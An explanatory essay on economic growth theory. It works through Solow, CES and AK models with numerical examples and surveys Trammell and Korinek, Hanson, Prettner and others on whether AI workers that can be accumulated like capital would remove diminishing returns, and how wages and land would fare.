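# The argument that AI makes labor accumulable and removes diminishing returns to capital

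## Why adding capital alone stops raising output, and how AI workers would change that

Economists who study growth usually divide the inputs to production into capital, which covers machines, buildings and equipment, and labor, which is human work. A society can build more capital by consuming less than it produces, but it cannot add workers in the same way. This difference leads to the best-known result of standard growth theory, that saving and investment can make a country richer only up to a point. Some economists and AI researchers now argue that artificial intelligence would remove this limit, because society could build AI systems and robots able to do people's jobs.

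The argument has four steps.

1. Investment can increase the stock of capital, but not the stock of human labor.
2. Production needs both, so labor holds output back: with a fixed number of workers, each further machine adds less than the one before. (Tested below, against measurements of how well capital replaces labor.)
3. AI systems and robots can do people's work, and investment can increase their number. (Tested below: how much of the work, and at what price.)
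4. Once labor can grow along with the machines, the limit disappears, and saving alone can sustain growth. (Tested below: land, or tasks that still need people, might set a limit of their own.)

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) calls an input accumulable when reinvesting output can increase its stock. Machines are accumulable but workers are not, because even if people invest in their skills, each person still has one body and limited hours. The most recent version of the idea, in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026), treats "artificial labour" as a separate input alongside capital and human labor. Artificial labour does tasks that would otherwise need a person, but it accumulates like capital because an investor can own it, copy it and buy more of it.

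### The Solow model with a fixed workforce

The second step rests on a model from 1956, when Solow, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, worked out what happens to an economy that saves a constant share of its output. A simple version needs one equation for production and one for investment. For production, take

Y = K^(1/3) L^(2/3)

where Y is output in a year, K the stock of capital and L the number of workers. Economists call this form Cobb–Douglas. It has constant returns to scale, so doubling both inputs doubles output. Doubling capital alone multiplies output by the cube root of two, a rise of 26 percent. Doubling it again brings another 26 percent, this time for twice as many new machines. These are diminishing returns to capital: each further unit adds less output when the amount of labor is fixed. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, gives the homely version,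 in which a third hammer is less useful than the first two to somebody with two hands.

For investment, let s be the saving rate, the share of output that people invest each year, and δ the depreciation rate, the share of capital that wears out each year. Then

change in K = sY − δK.

If L is fixed at 1, the saving rate is 20 percent and depreciation is 5 percent, an economy that starts with one unit of capital produces 1, invests 0.20 and loses 0.05 to depreciation, so its capital stock grows by 15 percent in the first year. With four units, it produces 1.59, invests 0.32 and loses 0.20. With eight units, it produces 2, invests 0.40 and loses 0.40, so all its saving goes into replacing worn-out capital and output stops growing.

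The capital stock stops growing because wear rises in proportion to the stock, while saving rises only with output, which grows more slowly than the stock. A country that saves more reaches a somewhat higher level of output before growth stops. Raising the saving rate from 20 to 30 percent brings the stock to 14.7 and output to 2.45, a one-time output gain of 22 percent.

Solow's own version differs slightly in that he counted output after replacing worn-out capital and let the workforce grow at a steady rate, so the need to equip new workers takes the place of wear in the calculations here. His economy settles at constant output per worker, and investment, whether in mine shafts or factories, cannot push it past that level. Technology that makes each worker more productive has raised output per worker in rich countries over the long run. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under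 Transformative AI*, put this progress at roughly 2 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution. The calculations here leave it out to show what capital can do alone.

There is a compact way to see where the trouble lies, which Peretto and Seater (2007), in *Factor-Eliminating Technical Change*, set out. Write F(K, L) for whatever function gives output from capital and labor. Under constant returns to scale, output per unit of capital is

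F(K, L) / K = F(1, L/K).

As capital accumulates, L/K falls towards zero, so output per unit of capital approaches F(1, 0), the amount one unit of capital produces without labor. If that amount is zero, the return to capital falls towards zero and depreciation eventually catches up with saving, whatever the saving rate. Labor stops growth in the Solow model because it is both essential and impossible to accumulate. If labor lacked either property, this result would no longer follow.

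Solow was aware of the second assumption. He and Paul Samuelson had earlier proved a theorem about economies in which every good helps to produce every other good. In a footnote to the 1956 paper, Solow explained that the theorem does not carry over because "capital cannot be used to produce labor." That reason would no longer hold with AI workers, since capital could then be used to produce labor.

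### How easily capital replaces labor

Cobb–Douglas is a special case, and a more general production function allows for economies in which capital replaces labor more easily, or less:

Y = (aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight a lies between zero and one. The substitution parameter ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the capital–labor elasticity, the percentage change in the ratio of capital to labor that firms use when the relative price of the two changes by one percent. Economists call capital and labor gross complements when σ is below one (so ρ is negative) and gross substitutes when σ is above one (so ρ is positive). Cobb–Douglas is the case where σ = 1 and ρ = 0. When ρ = 1, capital and labor are perfect substitutes, meaning a machine can always replace a worker at the same fixed rate.

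Two cases, both with a = 0.5 and L = 1, show how much depends on the elasticity. An elasticity of 0.5 gives ρ = −1, and the function simplifies to Y = 2K/(K + 1). An elasticity of 2 gives ρ = 0.5 and Y = 0.25(√K + 1)². The table also gives the labor share, the part of national income paid to workers, under the usual assumption that competition makes each worker's wage equal to what one more worker would add to output.

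| Capital | Output, σ = 0.5 | Labor share, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 2 | Output per unit of capital, σ = 2 | Labor share, σ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 9 | 1.80 | 90% | 4.00 | 0.44 | 25% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 99% | 30.25 | 0.30 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 2.00 (rounded up) | 99.99% | 2,550 | 0.26 | 1% |

At the lower elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, output can never exceed 2, however much capital there is. In the Cobb–Douglas case, output has no such ceiling and keeps rising as capital is added. At the lower elasticity, workers become the scarce input as capital grows, and nearly all income goes to them.

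At the higher elasticity, output has no ceiling. Returns to capital still diminish, but only towards a floor. Output per unit of capital falls from 1 to 0.30 as the stock grows from 1 to 100, and it approaches 0.25. That limit is again F(1, 0), the amount one unit of capital produces in a year with no workers. The labor share shrinks towards zero, but the wage rises from 0.5 to 2.75 between the first and third rows, because capital that substitutes imperfectly for workers also makes them more productive.

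Trammell and Korinek take today's elasticity of substitution between capital and labor to be at most one. Their central question is whether AI will make capital a close enough substitute for labor to drive growth on its own.

Models that divide production into tasks use a different elasticity, the task elasticity, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. It is usually lower than the capital–labor elasticity. Software might fully replace people at bookkeeping, but no amount of extra bookkeeping makes up for a shortage of nurses. So even when machines substitute very well for people in many tasks, an economy can still run short of the tasks that only people do.

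### The growth condition

It is tempting to conclude that an elasticity above one is all that capital-led growth requires. It isn't, because the machines still wear out. Dividing the investment equation by K gives the growth rate of capital:

growth rate of K = s(Y/K) − δ

With σ = 2 and a = 0.5, Y/K falls towards 0.25, so long-run growth is 0.25s − δ. If depreciation is still 5 percent, a saving rate of 20 percent gives long-run growth of 5 − 5, or zero. A saving rate of 30 percent gives 7.5 − 5, or 2.5 percent a year indefinitely, with no new workers and no new technology.

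The economy that saves 20 percent of its output is a borderline case. Its capital stock never stops growing, but the growth rate falls towards zero. At lower saving rates, growth stops, as it did in the Cobb–Douglas economy. With a saving rate of 10 percent, capital settles at 5.8 and output at 2.9, even though the elasticity is still 2. Faster depreciation raises the saving rate needed for long-run growth. If capital lost 10 percent of its value a year, the economy would have to save more than 40 percent of its output.

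Solow included this case among his examples, but with workforce growth instead of depreciation. Duffy and Papageorgiou (2000), in *A Cross-Country Empirical Investigation of the Aggregate Production Function Specification*, include both. Their condition is that the elasticity must exceed one, and the lower limit on output per unit of capital must exceed the sum of workforce growth and depreciation, divided by the saving rate.

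The saving rate may not stay constant, because some saving comes out of wages and automation may shrink wages. Edhan and Hellman build their model around this problem. They define "automation breakaway" as the condition under which saving out of the income from capital and artificial labor is enough to pay for continued automation. Before an economy gets there, automation still depends on workers' savings, and replacing workers rapidly can reduce the money available for further automation. But Trammell and Korinek cite work by Berg and colleagues showing that people who live mainly on wages currently save a smaller share of their income than people who live mainly on capital. If that pattern lasts, a shift of income towards capital owners would raise the saving rate and make the growth condition easier to meet.

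### When investment buys workers

In the example with an elasticity of 2, the economy behaves more and more like one in which output is simply proportional to capital:

Y = AK

Economists call an economy AK when its output is proportional to its capital stock, K. A is output per unit of capital, and since it does not depend on K, returns to capital do not diminish. Output grows at the rate sA − δ as long as the saving rate s, A and the depreciation rate δ stay constant.

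AI workers offer a second way for added capital to keep raising output, even if production needs labor as much as it ever did. In Y = K^(1/3) L^(2/3), growth from capital alone was bound to stall. Now suppose L counts machine workers as well as people, and a machine worker, meaning a machine or AI system that does one person's work, costs c to build. If machine workers already far outnumber people and wear out as fast as other machines, output is highest when a third of the total stock's value is ordinary equipment and two thirds is machine workers. Output per unit of total stock is then about 0.53/c^(2/3), regardless of the stock's size. Doubling the stock doubles both equipment and workers, so it doubles output.

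Growth now depends on c, the price of an AI worker. Suppose the economy saves 20 percent of output and capital depreciates by 5 percent a year. If c is 1, half of what a worker produced in a year in the stalled Solow economy, the economy grows by 5.6 percent a year. If c is 4, or two years of a worker's output, annual investment is only 4.2 percent of the capital stock. That is less than depreciation, so growth stops once there are many AI workers, even though they can be accumulated. The fourth step of the argument therefore requires AI workers to be cheap as well as capable.

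Peretto and Seater object that growth models relying on a high elasticity make growth a matter of luck. In those models, accumulation can go on forever if the elasticity happens to be above one, and no amount of research helps if it isn't. In their own model, firms pay for research that raises the exponent on capital (the 1/3 in the function above), so production gradually depends less on labor. The economy ends up either close to an AK economy or at Solow's standstill, depending on its saving rate and productivity. The case for AI workers is closer to this model than to those relying on a high elasticity, since it concerns a technology that people develop and that changes how much production depends on their labor.

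The change could be gradual and incomplete. *GATE*, from the research organisation Epoch AI (2025), simulates an economy in which growing computing power gradually automates labor tasks. It also lets users add an input that cannot be accumulated however good AI becomes, such as land or natural resources. Adding capital can then run into diminishing returns again, because land limits output as labor does in the Solow model.

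### Steady and accelerating growth

In an AK economy with a constant A, output grows exponentially, which means it rises by the same percentage every year. Steady growth of 2.5 percent a year is exponential, although people sometimes use the word for anything fast.

Suppose instead that technology improves A by 2 percent a year. Such an improvement raises the level at which the economy settles in the Solow model, but raises the growth rate in an AK economy. If A starts at 0.25, with a saving rate of 30 percent and depreciation of 5 percent, capital grows by 2.5 percent a year at first. After 35 years A has doubled and capital grows by 10 percent a year, and after 70 years by 25 percent. Output grows two points faster than capital throughout. This is double-exponential growth, in which the growth rate rises exponentially while output stays finite at every date.

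Hyperbolic growth is faster still, because the growth rate rises with the level of output. The equations then give infinite output at a finite date, called a finite-time singularity. For example, if the annual growth rate is 2.5 percent when output is 1 and rises in proportion to output, the first doubling takes 20 years, the second 10 and the third 5, and the doubling times add up to 40 years. Erdil and Besiroglu obtain growth of this shape when AI supplies the labor and part of output also pays for research, because better technology and more inputs then multiply each other. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) also reaches a finite-time singularity, without requiring an elasticity above one. In its model, the economy accumulates both capital and data. The data do not wear out as capital does, and they widen the range of tasks that machines can do.

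Trammell and Korinek (2020) point out in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, an earlier and longer guide to the same literature, that physics rules out both infinite output and eternal exponential growth. Output could still follow one of these paths for a while, until land, energy or something else runs short.

"Explosive growth" refers to the speed of growth, not the shape of its path. Erdil and Besiroglu use the term for world output rising more than 30 percent above its previous peak within a year. An AK economy growing at a constant 35 percent a year would qualify. The hyperbolic path in the example above reaches infinity in year 40, but its growth rate does not reach 30 percent until year 37.

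## Trammell and Korinek: capital that can replace workers

Trammell and Korinek first circulated their survey of growth under advanced AI in 2020. Their revision of September 2025 starts from an extreme case, an economy in which a machine can do anything a worker can. Output is then a sum:

Y = AK + BL

B is what one worker produces in a year, and A is what one unit of capital, or machine, produces in a year without a worker. People can consume output or turn it into more machines, so A is also the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

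Putting this production function into the investment equation from the previous section and dividing by K gives

growth rate of K = sA − δ + sBL/K.

The last term comes from saving out of workers' output. It shrinks toward zero as capital accumulates, leaving long-run growth of sA − δ. The labor share, BL/(AK + BL), also falls toward zero because capital keeps growing while the number of workers stays fixed.

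Suppose people save 20 percent of output, capital depreciates by 5 percent a year, and workers together produce 1. If A is 0.5, an economy that starts with two units of capital produces 2, half of it from workers. Fifty years later, output is 33 and the labor share is 3 percent. After a century, output is 394, the labor share is 0.25 percent, and growth has settled at 5 percent a year. If A is 2, long-run growth is 35 percent a year, fast enough to count as explosive.

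Perfect substitution has these effects only if A exceeds δ/s, which is 0.25 here. If A is 0.2, capital settles at 20 and output at 5, and workers keep earning a fifth of all income.

An A of 0.5 is also a more demanding assumption than it may seem. An economy with the same saving and depreciation rates and a fixed workforce, growing at 2 percent a year, produces 0.35 units of output a year from each unit of capital, and it needs workers to do so. To raise growth to 5 percent without extra saving, machines working alone would have to produce 0.5 units from each unit of capital, more than machines and people produce together in that economy.

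In the 2020 version, Trammell and Korinek explain the effect of substitution by comparing two rates: how fast capital can multiply and how fast workers become more productive. Output grows at the slower rate while capital and labor are gross complements, and at the faster rate once they are gross substitutes. If capital can multiply by 5 percent a year and workers improve by 2 percent, the switch to substitutes raises growth from 2 to 5 percent. If capital can multiply by only 1 percent a year, the switch raises growth from 1 to 2 percent, and AI has only freed the economy from a shortage of capital.

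### Why growth would accelerate

So far A has been constant. If it rises by a steady percentage each year, so does sA, which is the main part of the growth rate. Growth then becomes double-exponential, as in the AK example of the previous section. Human researchers can produce this result by improving machines at a steady pace, so it doesn't require automated research.

At present, inventors have more incentive to make workers more productive than to make machines more productive. Trammell and Korinek take the reason from the economist Daron Acemoglu. Capital accumulates along with output but labor does not, so labor is the scarce input, and inventors earn more by making the scarce input more productive. The economy with an elasticity of 0.5 in the previous section shows how large the difference can be. With one worker and 100 units of capital, doubling the productivity of machines raises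 output from 1.98 to 1.99, while doubling the productivity of the worker raises it to 3.92.

Perfect substitution reverses the incentive. In the example with A = 0.5, after 50 years, doubling workers' productivity would add 3 percent to output, while doubling A would add 97 percent and raise long-run growth from 5 to 15 percent. If the two kinds of research cost the same, it is typically efficient to do only the kind that improves machines. Shifting research toward machines could therefore turn a one-time rise in the growth rate into a continuing acceleration, with no increase in total research.

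### Whether people would go on saving

All these growth rates assume that people keep saving the same share of output, but interest rates would change a great deal, and that could change how much people save. Investors can lend money or buy machines, so the interest rate has to match what a machine earns after wear, which is 45 percent a year when A is 0.5. Returns that high might make people save more, because saving earns so much, or save less, because even a small sum set aside now would make them rich later. If the second effect were strong enough, saving would stop and growth would end.

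Trammell and Korinek answer with the standard condition for an investor who plans consumption over time:

growth rate of consumption = (interest rate − impatience) / η

Impatience is the yearly rate at which people discount the future. η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If someone's consumption doubles, one more unit is worth half as much to them when η is 1, and one thirty-second as much when η is 5. People with a high η see little reason to save now if they expect to be rich later.

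Even with an η of 5, the economy keeps growing. If impatience is 3 percent and A is 0.5, people save 27 percent of output and long-run growth is 8.4 percent. If A is 2, they save 22 percent and growth is 38 percent. The objection is right that people would save a smaller share as machines improved, but that share levels off near 20 percent (1/η) as A keeps rising.

The one exception is that consumption growth need not accelerate if η rises without limit, and fast enough, as people get richer. People would then be so close to having everything they want that no return could persuade them to postpone consumption. Trammell and Korinek state this exception but don't say how likely it is.

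Their condition also assumes that the owners of capital plan far ahead, but they cite several models in which retirees own most of the capital and want to spend it soon. Ray and Mookherjee (2021) partly answer this in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*. They prove that growth needs only some households to be patient, because those households keep accumulating whatever the others do. With A = 0.5 and 5 percent depreciation, one unit invested becomes 1.45 units a year later, so a household will keep accumulating if it values a unit of consumption next year at more than 69 percent of a unit today. This threshold is low, but the proof assumes that households live forever or care about their descendants as they do about themselves. It doesn't cover an economy owned by retirees who leave no bequests.

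*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht 2026), a reply to an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, argues that depreciation is the weak point. For capital to grow without bound, its return must always exceed depreciation plus what savers demand for waiting, which Albrecht puts at 3 to 5 percent a year, however large the capital stock becomes. Otherwise the capital share might climb to 60 or 70 percent and stop. Albrecht adds that the rapid progress needed to replace workers also makes last year's chips obsolete, and investors want compensation for that loss.

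If capital wears out faster, A must be higher for the economy to grow. If a third of capital wore out each year, A would have to exceed 1.67 at a saving rate of 20 percent. Obsolescence is different because a chip whose price has halved since a better model came out still does as much computation as before. The investor is poorer, but the economy can produce just as much. Obsolescence slows growth only if it discourages saving or leads owners to scrap chips that still work.

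### What happens to wages

Wages need not fall when labor's share of output falls, because workers would be getting a smaller share of a much larger output. With Y = AK + BL, one more worker adds B to output however many machines there are, so wages stay at B as capital accumulates. Wages become negligible relative to total income, but a worker can still buy what B bought before. The equation therefore does not imply Albrecht's claim that perfect substitution makes labor worthless regardless of the amount of capital.

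Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same mix of skills as the existing population, wages return to their old level once the country has built enough equipment for the larger workforce. If their skills differ, the two groups gain from trading with each other. Workers in the occupations where the immigrants are relatively best may lose, but the total earnings of the existing population rise.

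Robots with different strengths from people correspond to gross but imperfect substitution, with a capital–labor elasticity above one but not infinite. If workers' own productivity B is fixed, the production function from the previous section then gives

wage = (1 − a) × (output per worker)^(1/σ),

once units are chosen so that B equals 1. Wages grow roughly at the growth rate of output divided by σ. Even with an elasticity of 10, output growth of 35 percent a year raises wages by 3 percent a year, which is faster than the 2 percent or so of the industrial era. The labor share falls towards zero all the same.

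This result holds for other production functions too. Suppose capital and labor are the only inputs, doubling both doubles output, and returns to capital diminish at least slightly. Then more capital always raises what one more worker adds to output. If returns to capital don't diminish, more capital leaves that contribution unchanged, so it can't lower wages in either case.

#### The level at which wages stand still

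Theory gives little indication of how high B would be under perfect substitution. Korinek and Donghyun Suh calculated in 2024 that wages would rise, then fall, and stagnate at a low level once automation was complete. In a post on wages under full automation, Trammell calls the calculation misguided and reports that Korinek agreed there was no particular justification for how it takes the limit.

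The trouble is easy to reproduce. The function with an elasticity of 0.5 and a = 0.5 can take either of these forms, which are identical:

Y = (0.5/K + 0.5/L)^(−1)

Y = (1/(2K) + 1/(2L))^(−1)

In an economy with one machine and one worker, both forms give a wage of 0.5 when ρ is −1. Raising ρ to 1, with every other number unchanged, makes capital and labor perfect substitutes. The first form becomes Y = 0.5K + 0.5L, with a wage of 0.5, and the second becomes Y = 2K + 2L, with a wage of 2. Both forms describe today's economy equally well, but wages stay the same in the first and rise fourfold in the second, so data on today's production cannot be used to tell which is right.

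#### When capital leaves the workers

Wages can also fall, even with constant returns and no shortage of land. Trammell and Korinek show this with an economy that has two ways of producing. One uses robots alone. The other uses workers and their equipment:

Y = A(1 − z)K + (zK)^α (BL)^(1−α)

The fraction z of capital is equipment for workers, and α, the exponent on that equipment, can be taken as one third. Owners divide their capital between equipment and robots so that both earn the same return. When robots improve, owners move capital out of equipment until the little that remains earns as much as robots do.

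The economy in the previous section stalled with eight units of capital and one worker. Its equipment earned a return of 0.083 before wear, so owners have no reason to use robots until A exceeds 0.083.

| Output of a robot, A | Equipment per worker | Wage | Long-run growth at 20% saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| below 0.083 | 8 | 1.33 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 35% |

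With A = 2, the economy grows at an explosive rate, and its workers earn a fifth of what they earned when it was stagnant. Wages fell because robots improved, not because there was more capital. The improvement made the capital that workers use a poor investment by comparison. Better tools for workers could offset this. When α is one third, wages rise if B grows more than half as fast as A, so if robots improve by 10 percent a year, the technology that workers use must improve by more than 5 percent a year for wages to rise.

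Trammell thinks people with and without training in economics tend to make opposite mistakes about how capital that can replace workers affects wages. Economists conclude too quickly that more productive capital must raise wages, and forget that capital has different uses. Others ask why anyone would hire a person if a robot can do the job for the price of a little electricity. But under constant returns, that electricity also becomes valuable because it can produce so much, and its owner can gain without the worker losing. The worry is justified if robots crowd people out of something in fixed supply, such as land.

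### Robots next to ordinary equipment

A simple model with both robots and ordinary machines comes from Prettner (2017), in *A Note on the Implications of Automation for Economic Growth*. Ordinary capital complements labor, as in the Solow model, while "automation capital" replaces labor perfectly. With P for automation capital and the same exponents as before,

Y = K^(1/3) (L + P)^(2/3).

Suppose a fixed share of saving goes into robots, and a robot costs one unit of output. In the long run robots far outnumber people, and growth depends on that share. At the same saving and depreciation rates as before, putting a third of saving into robots gives 3.4 percent growth a year. Two thirds gives the fastest growth, 5.6 percent, the same as in the previous section's economy with machine workers at this price. Nine tenths gives 3.7 percent, because there is too little equipment for the robots.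 If only a tenth of saving goes into robots, growth stops.

Prettner thus finds that growth can continue forever without technological progress, and that it is fastest at one particular split of saving between machines and robots. Population growth lowers growth per person because the stock of machines and robots is shared among more people. In models where growth comes from research, by contrast, more people usually means more ideas.

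Heer and Irmen (2019), in *Automation, Economic Growth, and the Labor Share*, find a flaw in the fixed split of saving. Savers care about what their wealth earns, so they will hold both robots and ordinary machines only if both earn the same return. In the example, returns are equal when there are twice as many robots and people combined as ordinary machines. In the long run, two thirds of saving therefore goes into robots, which is the split that maximizes growth. Endless growth is still possible after this correction, at least with these numbers.

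Prettner estimated that automation explains about 14 percent of the decline in the US labor share over recent decades, but this result does not hold when Heer and Irmen recalculate the decline with equal returns. The model then greatly overestimates how much the US labor share fell over 50 years. Robots that replace workers perfectly, at the prices the calculation assumes, are therefore a poor description of the recent past. This does not show what later robots could do, but it is a reason not to treat the decline so far as the start of such growth.

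### Automating only the making of machines

In the models so far, the economy makes machines and consumption goods in the same way. Ray and Mookherjee separate them and find that capital can sustain growth under a narrower condition. Their economy has many consumption goods and separate sectors for machines, robots and education. Each sector combines machines with tasks that either people or robots can perform. Growth depends on what they call self-replication, which roughly means that robots and machines can make more robots at a bounded cost, without people.

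In their numerical example, making robots takes machines and labor, with an elasticity of substitution of only 0.5 between them. Even with unlimited machines, a person working for a year can produce at most two robots' worth of yearly services. So a robot that does more than half of a person's work can produce more than one robot's worth, and robots can multiply on their own. A robot that does half or less cannot replace itself, however cheap machines become. In that case, nobody builds robots, growth stops, and the labor share stays at 50 percent.

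Robots only just productive enough to reproduce would be very expensive. If a robot does as much as a person, its services cost 5.8 times the rent of a unit of machinery, but this rises to 66 times if it does only 60 percent as much. Cheap capital helps less and less as robots approach the point where they cannot reproduce.

Capital can thus drive growth even where machines combine with labor in fairly fixed proportions, if robots can supply the labor. An elasticity estimated while people do the tasks measures how well machines replace people now, but doesn't show whether robots could do those tasks.

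Ray and Mookherjee's argument for growth in national income requires full automation only in the sectors that make capital, robots and education. Some consumption goods can always require human labor. Ray and Mookherjee suggest live music and handmade pottery as possible examples. In Trammell and Korinek's simplified version, capital grows at the rate sA − δ, where s is now the share of capital used to make more capital. The rest helps people produce consumption goods. Returns to capital don't diminish in the production of new capital, so depreciation never catches up with that production.

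How much consumers benefit from this depends on how well capital replaces labor in producing the goods they buy. In the table, capital grows by 5 percent a year, and consumption goods are made with one worker and capital that starts at one unit. The labor shares are shares of the income from producing consumption goods.

| | Substitutes (σ = 2) | Cobb–Douglas (σ = 1) | Complements (σ = 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
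| Consumption at the start | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Consumption after 50 years | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Consumption after 100 years | 38.9 | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| Labor share at the start | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| Labor share after 100 years | 8% | 67% | 99% |

With substitutes, consumption growth approaches 5 percent a year and the labor share falls towards zero, as it did when machines could do everything. With complements, the economy has 131 times as much capital after a century but only twice the consumption. From then on, consumption can grow only as fast as workers become more productive. By then machines are so plentiful and cheap that making them accounts for hardly any of national income.

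In the Cobb–Douglas column, consumption grows at a third of the rate of capital, about 1.6 percent a year here, and would accelerate if A rose. Workers receive two thirds of the income from consumption goods throughout. The price of machines falls as their number grows, so the value of new machines stays in constant proportion to consumption, and the labor share of the whole economy is constant too. Growth driven by capital therefore does not have to reduce workers' share of income.

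Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it depends on an elasticity of exactly one. That objection is weaker over a century than over an infinite future, because an economy with an elasticity close to one could stay near the Cobb–Douglas outcome for generations. With an elasticity of 0.9 and a = 0.5, consumption cannot exceed 512 times its starting level. After 100 years it is 8.3 times that level, and the labor share has risen from 50 to 63 percent.

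Trammell and Korinek suggest that recent decades may already look a little like this, since manufacturing has come to use more capital while demand for workers in services has stayed high. But in ongoing work on the supply chains for robots and computer equipment, one of them has found little evidence that growth driven by the production of capital goods is about to take off.

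## Hanson: machine workers bought when wages rise, on a fixed supply of land

In the models of the previous section, machines that can replace workers are already available. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), the economist Robin Hanson asked when firms would start to buy them. In his model, computers are at first so expensive that firms use them only for the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage over people. Doing one job better makes all the others more valuable, so these computers complement human work, and wages rise with output. As computers get cheaper, firms give them more jobs, until computers supply most labor and mainly compete with people.

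With Hanson's example numbers, the simplest version of the model is

Y = T (H + U)^0.25 K^0.5 M^0.02

T is the general level of technology, H the number of people, U the number of machine workers, M ordinary computers, and K all other capital, including education. A machine worker replaces a person perfectly and costs as much as an ordinary computer. Computer prices halve every two years, the population grows by 1.5 percent a year, and general technology improves by 1 percent a year. Capital doesn't wear out, and firms can build any amount of it and use it immediately.

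The exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by 71 percent. Hanson assumed this to keep growth from accelerating without limit, and did not say what causes the diminishing returns. A fixed input such as land, with the remaining exponent of 0.23, would have the same effect.

Steady growth, in percent a year, is then

before machine workers: (1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3

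after: (1 + 0.27 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45

The 34.7 is the percentage rate at which a price falls each year if it halves every two years. Once machines supply the labor, the formula multiplies labor's exponent of 0.25 by this rate instead of by the slow rate of population growth. The divisor also shrinks, because investment can now increase the supply of labor. The time output takes to double falls from 16 years to 18 months.

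Most of the difference comes from the falling price of computers. If that price stayed constant, the same formula would give growth of 2.9 percent before the change and 4.3 percent after it. Growth in the tens of percent therefore depends on computers continuing to get cheaper about as fast as Hanson assumed.

Wages then fall as fast as computer prices, although owners of capital can still get richer. If people insist on human service in some jobs, so that labor keeps an exponent of 0.05, growth is 31 percent and wages rise with output.

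In a more gradual version, machines take over one type of job after another. In Hanson's example, the share of job types done by machines rises from a quarter to three quarters in four years. Over that time, output per person more than doubles and wages fall by a quarter.

Hanson thought such speeds were plausible partly because an earlier projection from past growth trends gave 2025 as the median date for a jump to doubling times of one to two years. No such jump has happened, though the projection was very uncertain and was not based on this model.

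### When a machine worker pays for itself

Trammell and Korinek simplify Hanson's argument by letting owners use capital either as equipment or as machine workers:

Y = T (equipment)^α (people + machine workers)^(1−α)

Suppose all capital is equipment at first. Another unit of it adds αY/K to output, and another worker adds (1−α)Y/L. A machine worker costs c, so whoever builds one gives up c units of equipment. This pays when

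(1−α)Y/L > c × αY/K, or K/L > c × α/(1−α).

The United States has roughly $70 trillion of capital and 165 million workers, or about $424,000 of capital per worker. With α at one third, a machine worker is worth buying once it costs less than twice that amount, or about $850,000.

If the country produces $29 trillion a year and two thirds of it goes to labor, workers receive an average of about $117,000 each. The other third gives capital a return of 13.8 percent. A machine that costs $850,000 and does $117,000 worth of work a year earns the same return as other capital if it lasts as long and needs no costly power or supervision.

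This calculation also assumes a steady price for machine workers, but in Hanson's model the price keeps falling, which gives buyers a reason to wait. If the price halves every two years, a machine bought today must earn another 34.7 percent a year to offset its loss in value. The highest price worth paying then drops from $850,000 to about $240,000.

Firms would eventually buy machine workers even if they never became cheaper, because technical progress keeps raising wages and capital per worker. If a machine worker costs $2 million, firms would buy it once capital per worker reaches $1 million, which takes 43 years at 2 percent growth. If it costs $10 million, they would buy it after about 125 years. Trammell and Korinek conclude that if anyone can build machines able to do all work, at whatever cost, growth driven by such machines will probably arrive at some point.

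That conclusion is weaker if people have to build the machines. The cost of a machine worker would then rise with wages, so buying one could remain unprofitable indefinitely.

Machine workers can also be worth buying without producing lasting growth. In the stalled economy with eight units of capital and one worker, they are worth buying at any cost below 16. If they cost 4, owners buy them and output rises from 2 to 5.2, but then growth stops again. Continued technical progress would restart growth by raising the output of each unit of capital.

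### Land in the place of labor

Machine workers need space, energy and minerals, and saving cannot create more land. Trammell and Korinek group such resources into a single fixed input and call it land:

Y = T × (capital and labor combined)^0.95 × land^0.05

Landowners receive a constant 5 percent of income. Since investment can now add labor as well as equipment, the model is the Solow model with land in place of workers.

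Suppose technology improves by 1 percent a year. Output rises by 1 percent directly, and investment out of the larger output eventually makes the stock of machines 1 percent larger too. That adds another 0.95 percent to output, which pays for still more machines, and so on. The total is

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + ... = 1/0.05 = 20 percent a year.

If only capital accumulates, and its share of income is one third, the same technical progress gives growth of 1.5 percent. Without technical progress, growth stops in both cases.

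These long-run results take a very long time to arrive. In the economy that grew by 5.6 percent a year when a machine worker cost 1, with a land share of 5 percent and no technical progress, the capital stock still grows by 3.5 percent a year after a century. It stops growing only at about 3 million times its original size. With 1 percent technical progress, output growth starts at 6.3 percent a year and rises to 10 percent after 50 years and 13 percent after 100, when output is 20,000 times its original level. A limit other than the 5 percent land share would probably have stopped growth before the growth rate reached 20 percent.

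Land matters more for wages. In the previous section, more machines always raised wages when machines were gross but imperfect substitutes for people. Here, with a land share of 5 percent and all progress going into machines, wages rise only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is below 20. If machines are perfect substitutes for people, wages fall.

### If resources are hard to replace

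Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, consider the case in which land and the other inputs are gross complements. As machines multiply, land becomes the scarce input and its share of income rises. In the long run, landowners receive all income, and output grows only as fast as technology makes land more productive. If that rate is 1 percent a year, growth is 1 percent instead of 20.

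How soon land would stop growth depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between land and all other inputs. The table is for an economy in which land starts with 5 percent of income and there is no technical progress.

| Elasticity between land and other inputs | Highest possible output, compared with the start |
| --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 20 times |
| 0.8 | 160,000 times |

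If the elasticity is 0.5, landowners receive half of all income by the time output has grown tenfold. If it is 0.8, the limit is so far off that it would hardly matter for centuries of ordinary growth.

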